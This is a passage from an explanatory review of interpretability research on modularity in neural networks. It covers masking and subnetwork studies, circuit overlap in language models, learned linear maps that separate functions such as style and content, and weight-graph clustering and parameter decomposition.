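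They also found little reuse in a more realistic setting. They trained a network on a series of tasks, each of which was to recognise handwritten digits with the pixels scrambled in a new way. They gave every task a new first layer, which could undo the scrambling and let the later layers do the same job as before. Tasks nevertheless shared less than 20 per cent of their weights until the network began to run out of unused ones. Starting each search with a strong preference for weights already in use made the later layers share much more.

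The lack of reuse may have arisen partly because the networks had room for duplicates. For addition and multiplication, Csordás and colleagues used a feed-forward network with five layers of 2,000 neurons, although one with layers of 400, 400 and 200 could solve the task. They also report that networks too small to fit their data tend to share more.

### General rules and particular combinations

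A network that lacks reuse might fail when familiar operations appear in new combinations. Csordás and colleagues investigated this with SCAN, a dataset in which a network must translate commands into actions, such as "jump twice" into JUMP JUMP. Networks often fail on SCAN when the test commands combine words in ways that did not appear in training.

One possible reason is that the network has a general rule for "twice" but hasn't learned that "jump" is the same kind of word as "walk". Another is that it has no general rule and only recognises particular combinations. To test these explanations, the researchers first trained networks on all kinds of combinations, so that they could learn that "jump" behaves like other verbs. They then froze the weights and trained a mask on a restricted set, in which "jump" appeared only alone but other verbs appeared in combinations. If the network had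 a general rule for "twice", the mask would need to keep it for the other verbs, and the masked network should still handle "jump twice".

Accuracy on the missing combinations fell sharply in both an LSTM and a transformer. The LSTM's mask removed almost half of the output weights for the JUMP action. Masks trained on easy problems from the Mathematics Dataset, a collection of school-level questions, also lost accuracy on harder problems of the same type, such as sorting longer lists or differentiating more complicated expressions. Csordás and colleagues concluded that the networks had weights for specific combinations, even where the same rules applied.

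That conclusion assumes that the mask keeps whatever the network normally uses. The penalty favours small subnetworks, so the mask might instead keep a shortcut that is good enough for the restricted set. To see whether masking changed the computation, the researchers masked only the early or only the late layers of several networks. Accuracy usually fell only slightly, which suggests that the late layers could still use the early layers' output, whichever were masked. The exception was a large feed-forward network trained on double addition, although a smaller version of it behaved like the others.

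They also looked for weights that a single class of images depends on. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, they learned a mask from nine of the ten classes and tested it on all ten. Accuracy on the missing class fell by 40 to 60 per cent in a simple network and by almost 100 per cent in a much deeper one, while accuracy on the other classes fell little. When aeroplanes were the missing class, the network tended to label them as birds or ships, which also appear against blue backgrounds. Some of the fall in accuracy may come from the way the mask is learned. If the images used to learn it contain no aeroplanes, suppressing the answer "aeroplane" is never penalised, so the mask may remove weights that other classes also use a little.

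### Subroutines within one task

*Break It Down* studies the parts of a single task. It defines structural compositionality as the extent to which a network breaks a task into subroutines and implements each in a module. In one task, a network receives four images and must pick the odd one out. In the other three, one shape is inside another and touching it. The network could answer perfectly either by detecting "inside" and "contact" separately and combining the results, or by learning a single template for images that have both properties.

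To test whether the network used separate modules or a single template, the researchers trained it on the full task, froze it, and learned a mask for "inside". They tested the subnetwork on two sets of puzzles. In one, the odd image had shapes that touched but weren't inside each other, so solving the puzzle required the "inside" subroutine. In the other, the odd image had one shape inside another without touching it, so solving the puzzle required "contact". If the network had a module for "inside", the subnetwork should do better on the "inside" puzzles, and the rest of the network should do better on the "contact" puzzles. With a single template, neither should do better on one set than on the other. Repeating the procedure with a mask for "contact" tests for a double dissociation.

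The image tasks covered every pairing of "inside", "contact" and the number of shapes. The researchers trained two versions of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on these tasks. They also trained BERT-Small, a transformer with four layers, on groups of sentences in which one sentence broke a rule about singular and plural words. In one language task, the rule applied to a subject and its verb. In the other, it applied to a pronoun such as "himself" and the noun it refers to.

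The subnetworks did significantly better on their own subroutine in all 16 combinations of network, task and subroutine. The ablation results were significant in only eight (five of the 12 image cases and three of the four language cases). Results also varied within a task. When ResNet-50 learned about contact and number together, contact seemed to have a module, but number appeared to be more spread out.

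The ablation results are also more convincing, because masks can make even untrained networks look specialised. The researchers compared ten cases with random networks. The subnetwork results differed significantly from random in only three cases, while the ablation results did so in seven (all four language cases and three of the six image cases). In one image network with good ablation results, the weights selected for "inside" and "number" also overlapped very little, with an IoU between 0.03 and 0.12 in the convolutional layers and at most 0.32 in the final ones.

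The way the researchers chose their masks probably makes networks look more modular than they typically are. For each network and subroutine, they tried 24 combinations of settings and kept the one for which ablation gave the largest difference in the expected direction on validation data. They then trained new masks with those settings and tested them on separate data. The reported differences therefore hold on new data, but they come from the settings most favourable to modularity. For the random networks, the researchers reused the settings chosen for the trained ones instead of searching again, which may have widened the gap between the two.

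Pretraining made BERT-Small more consistently modular, and different runs of the mask search agreed more often. For the singular version of the pronoun task, this comparison excludes two of the three pretrained networks because they never learned it. Pretraining ResNet-50 on unlabelled versions of the images brought no clear benefit.

### How much the two studies disagree

Both studies found some specialisation. *Break It Down* doesn't test reuse, so the two studies don't conflict on that point, although they appear to. Each of its networks learned only one task and so had no second task in which to reuse a subroutine such as "inside". The networks that learned addition twice could also pass *Break It Down*'s test, since removing one adder left the other working. Testing reuse would require training one network on both "inside and touching" and "inside and the right number", finding its "inside"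 subnetwork on one task, and checking whether removing that subnetwork also damaged performance on the other task.

Csordás and colleagues didn't look for a subnetwork that performs one operation within a longer command, such as "twice" in SCAN. *Break It Down* presents its own experiments as filling this gap, though they use different tasks. A network might have a subnetwork for "twice" and still need extra weights to apply it to "jump".

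The main disagreement is about what kind of solution networks learn. Csordás and colleagues concluded that their networks had failed to learn general, compositional algorithms, while *Break It Down* argues that ordinary training can produce compositional solutions without special symbolic mechanisms. The results are compatible if networks can divide a task into parts that are too specific to reuse elsewhere. *Break It Down* leaves open whether the structure it finds helps networks handle new combinations, the ability that the SCAN experiments measured.

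### Subnetworks that several tasks share

Later studies have compared subnetworks, often called circuits, across larger sets of tasks. A circuit is the set of components and connections responsible for a particular behaviour. Its components may be individual neurons or whole attention heads and MLP blocks.

Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, trained a transformer with 58 million weights to perform ten operations on strings of symbols, such as copying, reversing or repeating a string. They learned a mask over neuron activations to identify the circuit for each operation. Related operations often had overlapping circuits. For reversing a string, swapping its first and last symbols, and moving its first symbol to the end, each pair of circuits had an intersection over union (IoU) between 0.36 and 0.42. About 60 per cent of the smaller circuit in each pair lay inside the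 larger one. Random masks would rarely overlap so much, because no circuit kept more than 39 per cent of the network's activations.

Despite their overlap, these three circuits were worse at each other's tasks than some circuits that overlapped less. The evidence of reuse was better for copying. The copy circuit was the smallest and lay largely inside the others, and the circuit for repeating a string could also copy one with 90 per cent accuracy. But the copy circuit couldn't repeat a string, even though repeating is just copying twice.

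Mondorf and colleagues also combined two circuits by keeping every neuron that belonged to either one. Neither the repeat circuit nor the reverse circuit could perform "echo", which adds a second copy of the last symbol, but the combined circuit reached 78 per cent accuracy. This is consistent with the circuits being reusable parts, but the full network had already learned to echo, and the combined circuit contains more of that network than either circuit alone. Part of the improvement may therefore come from restoring neurons that happen to be useful.

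In *Task-specific Subnetwork Discovery in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Underwater Navigation*, Liu, Laux and colleagues (2026) examined networks trained by reinforcement learning, where a network learns from rewards, to steer a simulated vehicle towards a chosen target, such as a crab or an octopus. Extra inputs, the context variables, specify the target. Of the weights that at least one task used, 98 per cent belonged to every task's subnetwork and only about 1.5 per cent to a single task's. Of the task-specific weights, 85 per cent connected the context variables to the next layer. A simpler grid world gave similar figures.

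This result fits the idea that sharing follows inputs and outputs, although it looks like the opposite of double addition. All the navigation tasks use the same sensors and controls, and only the target changes. The masks also removed only 33 per cent of the weights in the underwater network and 13 per cent in the grid-world one, so some weights may have counted as shared because the penalty was too weak to remove them. The evidence for specialisation in the underwater network is weak, because the network had learned a mediocre policy and its subnetworks did about as well on other targets as on their own. Liu and colleagues leave it to future work to test the context connections by removing them.

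In language models, some early results suggested that related tasks share an algorithm. For example, Merullo and colleagues found in 2024 that 78 per cent of the attention heads in GPT-2's circuit for working out who receives an object in a sentence also belonged to its circuit for identifying an object's colour. But Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, point out that tasks may share a component simply because the model needs it for everything.

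Li and Subramani extracted circuits for six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions, from several language models. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they estimated how much each component contributed to the answer and kept the top 10 per cent. A task's circuit consisted of the components kept in at least half of its examples. They did this once with whole attention heads and MLP blocks, and once with individual MLP neurons.

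| Measure | Attention heads and MLP blocks | MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy lost when removing a task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

The circuits made of large components were consistent across examples of the same task but not specialised. Removing the circuit for one task did about as much damage as removing the circuit for an unrelated one. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of them entire MLP blocks with thousands of neurons each. Addition was a partial exception. Removing the components found only in its circuit reduced accuracy by 95 per cent on addition and 25 per cent on other tasks. The neuron circuits were specialised, but different examples of the same task mostly used different neurons.

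The results also depend on how researchers estimate each component's contribution. Li and Subramani tried two methods and found that the large-component circuits they got with each for the same task had an average IoU of only 0.23. Circuits they got with one of the methods for different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56. A small overlap between circuits from different studies could therefore be due to a difference in method rather than in how the model does the tasks.

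Even a reliable finding that two tasks share a component doesn't establish that the component does the same thing in both. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) gives a clear example from its study of attention heads whose outputs researchers can translate into words. One head in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct produces words related to "cities" when the task is to name a country's capital, and to "companies" when it is to name a product's maker. On average, 73 per cent of such heads for a given task were the same whether the prompt gave instructions or examples, and these shared heads produced the same outputs under both kinds of prompt.

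Conversely, different sets of heads can do partly the same job. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) examines heads involved in a language model's tendency to reuse material from its prompt. Searches based on different relations between words selected different sets of heads, but these sets repeatedly contained a common component whose effects carried over to other kinds of relation. The different selections therefore don't by themselves show that each relation has a separate module.

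Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, tested more directly whether a shared part does the same thing in different tasks. Their prompts stated which links existed between three points, A, B and C, and the instruction asked either whether there was a path from A to C through B or whether there was a direct link from A to C. They slightly changed the output of the same attention heads under each instruction and measured the effect on later parts of the model. In one small model, an early head's influence on a later one more than doubled when the instruction changed, even though the stated links stayed the same.

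They then switched the task without changing the prompt. They edited the activations in an early layer of Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B so that a model instructed to check one link checked another instead. The same later heads began to respond to the new link. For each prompt, they also estimated how changes in one head affected a later head, both before and after the edit. Using the estimate that matched the current task, instead of an average of the two, reduced the error in predicting the later head's response by 53.6 per cent in Gemma but only 5.0 per cent in Qwen.

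A mask would count these heads as shared, because both tasks need them. To find out whether the heads perform the same function in both tasks, a researcher has to check what information they respond to and how they affect the rest of the model in each task.

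## Functions that are separate across directions but mixed in neurons

Two functions can share every neuron in a layer and still be separable, like sentiment and genre in the review reader's mixed layer. One way to separate them is to rotate the axes. Suppose a network computes two quantities, a and b, and stores them in two neurons:

neuron 1 = (a + b)/√2

neuron 2 = (a − b)/√2.

If a is 3 and b is 1, the activations are about 2.83 and 1.41. Silencing either neuron would make both quantities wrong.

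But the two activations are also the coordinates of a point, and coordinates depend on the choice of axes. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives these new coordinates:

(neuron 1 + neuron 2)/√2 = a

(neuron 2 − neuron 1)/√2 = −b.

Setting the second coordinate to zero and rotating back puts both neurons at about 2.12. The formulas still give 3 for a but now give 0 for b. Saha and colleagues looked for rotations like this one, and for more flexible maps, in recurrent networks, image models and language models.

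### Three levels of modularity

Their method multiplies a layer's activations h by a matrix Q and splits the result into three blocks:

z = Qh = [z_A, z_B, z_res].

The first block should carry function A and the second function B. The third holds everything else the layer encodes, which would otherwise have to go into one of the first two.

At the unit level, Q can only reorder the neurons, so each module is a set of whole neurons. At the orthogonal level, Q can also rotate the axes, as in the example above. At the linear level, Q can be any invertible matrix that doesn't stretch some directions too much more than others. Each level includes the one before it, so the strictest level that separates two functions indicates how the network arranges them.

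Some functions need the linear level. Suppose neuron 1 carries a + b and neuron 2 carries b. The difference between the neurons gives a, and neuron 2 alone gives b. No rotation can provide both coordinates, because the directions (1, −1) and (0, 1) aren't perpendicular. But the matrix

Q = [1 −1; 0 1]

turns the activations into (a, b). Setting b to zero and applying the inverse of Q leaves a in neuron 1 and nothing in neuron 2.

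The limit on stretching caps Q's condition number, which is the most Q stretches any direction divided by the least. A rotation has a condition number of 1, and the matrix above has one of about 2.6. If neuron 2 carried only 0.01 × b, Q would have to multiply it by 100 to recover b. The condition number would then be about 200, and Q would multiply any noise in neuron 2 by 100 too. A very high condition number can therefore mean that Q is amplifying a very weak signal.

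### Why some networks have specialised neurons

The first test revisits a puzzle from 2019. A group of neuroscientists trained recurrent networks on 20 tasks like those used in monkey experiments, such as remembering a direction or choosing the stronger of two stimuli. In networks with the softplus activation function, ln(1 + eˣ), the neurons formed clusters that each served a group of related tasks. Silencing a cluster impaired those tasks but not others. Networks with the tanh activation function, which ranges from −1 to 1, could also learn the tasks but showed no such clusters.

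In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) studied what the clusters do, using 15 similar tasks. They looked for fixed points, which are patterns of activity that stay the same as long as the input does. When a network had to remember a direction, its activity typically settled near the point for that direction on a ring of fixed points. When they gradually changed the input that specifies the task from one memory task to another, the ring moved smoothly and stayed intact, which suggests that both tasks used the same memory mechanism. Silencing the neurons that supported a mechanism mainly harmed the tasks that needed it.

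The mechanisms were also reusable. In one experiment, Driscoll and colleagues trained networks on two tasks, responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus and remembering a direction. They then froze the networks and trained only the weights from a new input, which signalled a task that combined the two. The networks learned it about as quickly and as well as networks that had practised all 14 of the other tasks. Networks that had not practised responding in the opposite direction learned much more slowly or failed to learn the task.

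This is much more reuse than Csordás and colleagues found in the networks that learned addition twice. Spare capacity doesn't explain the difference, because networks nearly ten times larger still shared their mechanisms. A more likely reason is that these tasks used the same output neurons and stimulus inputs, whereas the two addition tasks had separate ones. Monkeys' brains may work similarly. *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces* (2026) reports that monkeys performing several tasks represented stimuli and movements in subspaces that the tasks shared.

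Driscoll and colleagues also proposed an explanation for the lack of clusters in tanh networks. Mechanisms that could interfere with each other need perpendicular subspaces. Two activation patterns x and y are perpendicular if

x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + … = 0.

Two activity patterns are perpendicular when the products of their activations at each neuron sum to zero. If activations can't be negative, every product must be zero, so the two patterns can't share an active neuron. Tanh activations can be negative, so the patterns (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular even though both use both neurons. Softplus activations are never exactly zero, but a penalty on activity pushed them towards zero during training.

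A network's input, as well as its activation function, can affect whether its neurons specialise. Johnston and Fusi (2026), in *When and why modular representations emerge*, found that specialised groups of neurons emerged to support context-dependent behaviour only when the input was low-dimensional, meaning it varied in few independent ways.

Driscoll and colleagues concluded that tanh networks have clusters that don't line up with individual neurons. Their evidence was that tanh and softplus networks had similar patterns of activity for the same parts of the tasks. They hadn't removed one of these clusters to see which tasks the network got worse at.

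### Removing one task from a recurrent network

Saha and colleagues ran that test. They trained networks of 256 neurons on 11 of the tasks, and both softplus and tanh networks exceeded 95 per cent accuracy on all of them. The main comparison was between two tasks that have little in common: responding in the opposite direction to a stimulus, and choosing the stronger of two stimuli. To measure how specialised each neuron was, the researchers compared how much its activity varied in the two tasks:

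(variance in task A − variance in task B) / (variance in task A + variance in task B).

A neuron that varies only in task A scores 1, one that varies only in task B scores −1, and one that varies equally in both scores 0. In the softplus network, 74 per cent of neurons scored above 0.5 or below −0.5, compared with 30 per cent in the tanh network.

The researchers then froze each network and learned a matrix Q for it. They trained one linear readout to produce the correct answers for task A from z_A alone, and another to produce those for task B from z_B alone. The loss was

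L = L_task(f_A(z_A), y_A) + L_task(f_B(z_B), y_B) + λL_reg,

where f_A and f_B are the readouts, y_A and y_B are the correct answers, and the last term keeps Q within its level. This loss rewards each subspace for containing enough information to do its own task. It doesn't directly penalise a subspace for also containing information about the other task.

To test the result, they set one subspace to zero at every time step, converted back to neuron activations and let the network continue. The double dissociation index summarises the damage:

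DDI = max(min(Δ₁ˢᵉˡ, Δ₂ˢᵉˡ) − max(Δ₁ᶜᵒˡ, Δ₂ᶜᵒˡ), 0).

Here Δˢᵉˡ is the fall in accuracy on the targeted task and Δᶜᵒˡ is the collateral fall on the other task. Suppose removing A's subspace lowers accuracy by 60 points on A and 10 on B, while removing B's lowers it by 50 points on B and 5 on A. The index is the smaller targeted fall minus the larger collateral fall, or 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40.

| Level | Softplus network | Tanh network |
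|---|---|---|
| Neurons, chosen by their variance | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the tanh network, removing the most specialised neurons impaired other functions so much that the index was zero. A learned reordering of the neurons raised it only to 0.08, but a rotation produced a clear double dissociation. This result supports Driscoll and colleagues' conclusion and corrects the impression that tanh networks have no modules.

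The procedure favoured separation in one respect. Every 100 rounds of training, the researchers estimated how selectively the current map could impair each task, and they kept the map with the highest estimate. They also started the search for a linear map from a learned rotation and kept that rotation as a candidate, so the linear map could hardly do worse than the rotation on this estimate. But this doesn't explain why the index rose from 0.00 to 0.37, and they calculated the final index on new trials.

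Tasks that share a computation didn't separate. For example, the task of choosing the stronger stimulus overlaps in computation with a version that adds a delay and another that requires ignoring some of the stimuli. For these pairs, the highest index any linear map achieved was 0.05 in softplus networks and 0.002 in tanh networks. This would be expected if the tasks reuse the same mechanism for comparing stimuli, but failing to find a map that separates them doesn't prove that they do.

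A second experiment used a task in which the network sees moving coloured dots and must report either their motion or their colour, depending on a signal. In ten tanh networks, neither reordering nor rotation separated the two decisions, whatever the size of the subspaces. Linear maps did, with an index of about 0.28 for subspaces of 15 dimensions. These are the average accuracies after removing each part:

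| Subspace removed | Accuracy on motion (%) | Accuracy on colour (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2 | 87.2 |
| Motion | 50.8 | 83.6 |
| Colour | 84.6 | 55.8 |
| Remainder | 72.4 | 72.0 |

The index understates this separation because guessing is right half the time, so even a perfect double dissociation would score only about 0.37. However, removing the activity outside both subspaces lowered accuracy by about 15 points on each decision, so the network also relies on that activity.

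The same networks show that a direction can encode a signal without the network relying on it much. The researchers used linear regression to find the single direction that best predicted the strength of the motion signal, and another for colour. Each accounted for about 77 per cent of the variation in its signal, and the two were nearly perpendicular. But removing either one changed accuracy by less than 0.5 per cent. The decisions depended on subspaces with more dimensions, which a researcher looking only for the most predictive direction would have missed.

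### Content and style in image models

Saha and colleagues tried to separate a picture's content from its style in image models. They combined 800 photographs with the styles of 800 paintings to make 640,000 training images. Each image was paired with one that had the same content in a different style, and with another that had different content in the same style.

They trained Q with a contrastive loss, which rewards a subspace for placing an image near its counterpart and far from other images:

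L_A = −average of log [exp(sim(z_A(x), z_A(x⁺))/τ) / Σ_j exp(sim(z_A(x), z_A(x_j))/τ)].

x⁺ is the counterpart that shares property A with image x, x_j are the other images, sim measures similarity, and τ sets how sensitive the loss is to differences in similarity. The total loss adds a corresponding term for the second property.

The test set combined 100 new photographs with 100 new styles, so every image had 99 others with the same content and 99 with the same style. For each image, the researchers found its 99 nearest neighbours in each subspace. Style selectivity is the share of neighbours in the style subspace that have the same style as the image, divided by the equivalent share in the content subspace. If 80 per cent of the neighbours matched in the style subspace and 5 per cent in the content subspace, the ratio would be 16. A ratio of 1 means no separation. Content selectivity is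 calculated the same way, with style and content swapped.

| Model and property | Neurons | Rotation | Linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-Base, style | 1.1 | 7.2 | 16.1 |
| Swin-Base, content | 1.0 | 2.6 | 5.3 |
| ConvNeXt Base, style | 0.9 | 7.4 | 15.3 |
| ConvNeXt Base, content | 1.7 | 3.4 | 10.1 |
| ResNet-50, style | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| ResNet-50, content | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 |

Swin-Base is a transformer, while ConvNeXt and ResNet are convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. Most of the other models resembled Swin-Base, but none of the ResNets showed much separation. Saha and colleagues suggest that ResNets encode style in a way that a linear map can't easily separate. The search may also have failed, since they report it is sensitive to settings such as the learning rate.

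The separation in Swin-Base was also uneven. When the researchers looked only at the nearest neighbour, the style subspace found an image with the same content 69 per cent as often as the content subspace did, but the content subspace found one with the same style only 14 per cent as often as the style subspace did. The content subspace had therefore lost most of the information about style, while the style subspace still held a lot of information about content.

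Another test used pictures that combine the outline of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. The content subspace tended to group these pictures by shape, and the style subspace by texture. But both subspaces matched textures well, partly because the test counted any texture from the same broad category as a match.

### Syntax and meaning in language models

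The language experiments used the same contrastive loss. They paired each sentence with a paraphrase, which had the same meaning, and with a sentence that another language model had written to the same grammatical template, which had the same syntax. The researchers tested the maps on 627 new sentences, each with 70 paraphrases and 70 template matches. One test was to identify a single template match among 70 paraphrases, and the other was to identify a single paraphrase among 70 template matches.

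The syntax score shows how much better the syntax subspace was than the meaning subspace at finding the template match. If they succeeded 80 and 20 per cent of the time, the score would be (80 − 20)/80 = 0.75. The meaning score is the equivalent for paraphrases. These are the scores when only the nearest neighbour counted:

| Model and property | Neurons | Rotation | Linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
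| Pythia 160M, syntax | 0.17 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Pythia 160M, meaning | 0.04 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Pythia 410M, syntax | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Pythia 410M, meaning | 0.16 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| GPT-2 XL, syntax | 0.00 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| GPT-2 XL, meaning | 0.00 | 0.48 | 0.79 |

Rotation accounts for most of the improvement. The "neurons" scored here are axes of the residual stream, which have no special status, rather than neurons inside the MLPs, so their low scores are less surprising than they look.

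All three models are small by current standards; the largest has 1.5 billion weights. The test also doesn't establish that the subspaces capture syntax and meaning in general. Saha and colleagues acknowledge that paraphrases often share words, which makes them easier to match. They consider the syntax result more striking because template matches rarely had the same word fragment in the same position. But that measure misses shared words whose positions differ slightly. For one sentence, they print ten template matches, such as "Birds communicate through songs in their throats when nesting", and all ten contain "through", "their" and "when". A subspace that only tracked these function words could do well without representing grammatical structure.

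*Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) used a different method and reached a more cautious conclusion. It averaged the representations of sentences with the same meaning, then removed that average direction from each sentence's representation. Sentences with the same syntax remained about as similar as before. After a corresponding test that removed directions for syntax, however, the study concluded that meaning is only partly separable from syntax.

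### Could the map create the separation?

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, any algorithm can be matched perfectly to any deep network if the map between them is unrestricted. In its experiments, nonlinear maps achieved almost perfect matches even with randomly initialised networks. Linear maps are far more restricted, but a matrix for 256 neurons still has 65,536 adjustable entries.

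As a control, Saha and colleagues tried 100 random maps for each of the ten networks that judged motion and colour. These maps stretched space by the same amounts as the learned map but in different directions. Their average index was 0.0009, compared with 0.26 for the learned maps. They also shuffled the correct answers and learned the maps again, which gave an index of 0.01. In Swin-Base, learning a map from shuffled content and style labels left selectivity close to 1.

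These results rule out chance and show that the labels have to correspond to something in the representation. They are weaker evidence that the network had already separated the two functions. Shuffled labels have no consistent relationship to the representation, so the map would fail whether or not the network had separated the functions.

Failures with correct labels are more informative. The map had just as much freedom with the pairs of related tasks and with the ResNets, but it didn't produce a separation. In a test on stylised pictures of handwritten digits, it also failed to separate the exact content of an image from which digit it showed. No method could do this, since the exact content determines the digit. The test therefore shows that the scores don't rise automatically, but not what happens when a network has mixed two separable properties.

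Some of the maps for Swin-Base had condition numbers around 10,000, which means they stretched some directions far more than others. The image test counts nearest neighbours, and stretching a faint direction makes it count for more in the distance between images. A property can therefore dominate a subspace even if it barely affects the original representation. Saha and colleagues found good separation across a wide range of condition numbers, and rotations, which don't stretch anything, raised style selectivity in Swin-Base to 7.2. The further gain to 16.1 is harder to interpret.

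They don't report the control that Cao and colleagues ran for masks, which here would mean learning a map with the correct labels on an untrained copy of an image or language model. Some of the separation might appear in an untrained model too.

The larger difference is in the kind of evidence. Removing a subspace from the recurrent networks changed what they could do. The image and language results show only that two subspaces contain different information, and the model might not use both. In comparisons with brain scans, style subspaces better predicted activity in early visual areas, and content subspaces better predicted activity in later ones. This suggests that the split is meaningful, but not that the model depends on it. Saha and colleagues propose removing the content subspace from an image model and checking whether it can still judge textures but no longer recognise objects. This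 test could mislead if the removal put the model into states that no real image produces.

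## Searching for parts without naming them in advance

Saha and colleagues had to choose which functions to separate before they could learn a map, and the mask studies also required this choice. But a network may have parts that nobody thought to look for, so some researchers search first and then interpret what they find. They still have to decide what kind of part to search for, and have tried groups of neurons, pieces of weight matrices and single neurons.

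### Cutting a network into clusters

An engineer who builds a machine out of modules usually puts many connections inside each module and few between them. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, looked for this pattern in trained networks by treating the weights as a graph. Each neuron is a point, and the line between neurons i and j has a strength A_ij equal to the size of the weight between them, whatever its sign. A good division of the graph into clusters X₁, …, X_k has a low normalised cut:

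n-cut = Σ_i W(X_i, X̄_i) / vol(X_i).

W(X_i, X̄_i) is the total strength of the connections that leave cluster i. The volume, vol(X_i), is the total strength of all connections attached to the cluster's neurons, with connections inside the cluster counted twice, once from each end. If the volume is 100 and 30 of it leads outside, the cluster adds 0.3 to the n-cut. Dividing the n-cut by the number of clusters gives the average share of connection strength that leaves a cluster.

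Trying every possible division would take far too long, so Filan and colleagues used spectral clustering, which finds an approximate answer. It starts from the matrix

L = D⁻¹(D − A),

where D has each neuron's total connection strength on its diagonal. The first k eigenvectors of L give every neuron k coordinates, and strongly connected neurons tend to get similar ones. The k-means algorithm then groups neurons whose coordinates are close together.

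This procedure returns clusters for any network, even a random one. As a control, the researchers shuffled the weights within each layer, which keeps the same weights but destroys their arrangement. The table shows results for networks that classify handwritten digits (MNIST) or clothing (Fashion-MNIST). The researchers divided each network into ten clusters. They deleted 90 per cent of each network's weights during training, and trained some networks with dropout, which switches off random neurons at each training step.

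| Networks (ten of each) | Strength leaving a cluster, trained (%) | Same, shuffled (%) | Networks that beat all 320 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 71 | 74 | 10 |
| Digits, dropout | 67 | 74 | 10 |
| Clothing | 70 | 73 | 9 |
| Clothing, dropout | 65 | 73 | 10 |

The difference is reliable but small. Randomly assigning neurons to ten equal clusters would leave about 90 per cent of the connection strength crossing between clusters, so the algorithm achieves most of its improvement even on shuffled weights. The arrangement of weights produced by training accounts for only 3 to 9 percentage points. An earlier version of the work, *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), describes the trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

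Results for other networks varied. Large image models trained on ImageNet were more clusterable than nearly all of their shuffles, but mid-sized ones trained on CIFAR-10 usually weren't unless they were trained with dropout and had weights deleted. With only two clusters, none of the digit or clothing networks was clearly more clusterable than its shuffles. The n-cut score can also be misleading. Some networks scored near zero because a few neurons had become almost disconnected from the rest, so Filan and colleagues retrained those networks.

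They suspected that clusters form when different parts of a network compute different things. To test this, they put two digits side by side in each image. In one version, the digits matched and the network had to name them. In the other, the digits could differ and the network had to give the last digit of their sum, so it would help to process each half separately before combining the results. As predicted, networks trained on the second version differed more from their shuffled versions, but their n-cuts were no lower than those of networks trained on the first.

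This is indirect evidence at best, because the graph contains no information about what any neuron does. In the earlier example of two neurons carrying a + b and a − b, both neurons connect equally strongly to both inputs. A graph would show them as one cluster, even though removing a direction could remove a or b. Even extremely sparse connections between modules did not always separate the modules' functions in an experiment by Béna and Goodman, cited in *Clustering units in neural networks* (Lange, Rolnick and Kording, 2022).

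### Grouping neurons that behave alike

Lange and colleagues grouped neurons by behaviour instead of by connections. Similar behaviour could mean responding to the same inputs or having the same effects. In the review reader, for example, a neuron for "dreadful" and one for "tedious" respond to different words, but both push the output towards "negative".

They used two upstream measures, which compare what drives two neurons. One is the covariance of their activations across images, and the other is whether changes to the same pixels affect both. They also used two downstream measures, which compare the neurons' effects. One is whether they push the network's outputs in the same direction. The other is the size of

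∂²L / ∂h_i ∂h_j,

averaged over images, which shows how much the effect of neuron i on the loss L depends on the activation of neuron j. Each measure also had a normalised version, which made eight in total.

For each measure, the researchers looked for the clusters with the highest modularity score:

Q = Σ_c (s_c − a_c²).

Here s_c is the share of all pairwise similarity that lies within cluster c, and a_c is the share attached to the neurons in that cluster, including their similarity to neurons elsewhere. Subtracting a_c² removes the similarity expected within the cluster by chance. If two clusters each have half the total similarity attached to their neurons, and 80 per cent of all similarity lies within clusters, Q is 0.8 − (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.3.

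They applied this to 249 small digit classifiers trained with different settings, and to 500 untrained ones for comparison. Dropout raised Q more than any other setting, though they had expected it to lower Q by spreading functions over many neurons. Q rose because dropout made neurons within a cluster behave almost like copies of each other. Copies help a network that keeps losing neurons at random, but a group of them isn't a module in the usual sense. Lange and colleagues suggest that the same redundancy may explain why dropout made Filan and colleagues' networks more clusterable.

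The clusters from the two upstream measures were mostly the same, as were those from the two downstream measures, but the upstream clusters were very different from the downstream ones. So neurons that respond to the same things don't necessarily have the same function, at least in these networks. Agreement between methods can also be misleading, since much of the agreement between the downstream measures was already present in untrained networks.

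### Writing the weights as a sum

Clustering puts each neuron in exactly one part. Parameter decomposition drops that restriction by writing the network's full set of weights θ as a sum:

θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C.

A mask has to give each weight to a part whole or not at all, whereas a sum can split it. For example, the weights that turn inputs a and b into a + b and a − b are

[1 1; 1 −1] = [1 0; 1 0] + [0 1; 0 −1].

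The first piece carries *a* and the second carries *b*, although each piece uses both neurons. When *b* is zero, removing the second piece has no effect. Parameter decomposition looks for pieces like these, most of which are unnecessary for any given input.

In the podcast interview *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition* (AXRP, 2025), Sharkey says the method came partly from dissatisfaction with sparse autoencoders. These are separate networks that learn to approximate each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a long list, so they describe the activations but not the weights that produced them.

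The first version of the method appeared in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), which applied it to toy networks, including ones that perform more computations than they have neurons. The method assumes parameter linearity, which means that for each input, there are pieces that can be removed in any combination without much effect on the output. This held approximately in the toy networks, but whether it holds in ordinary networks has to be tested.

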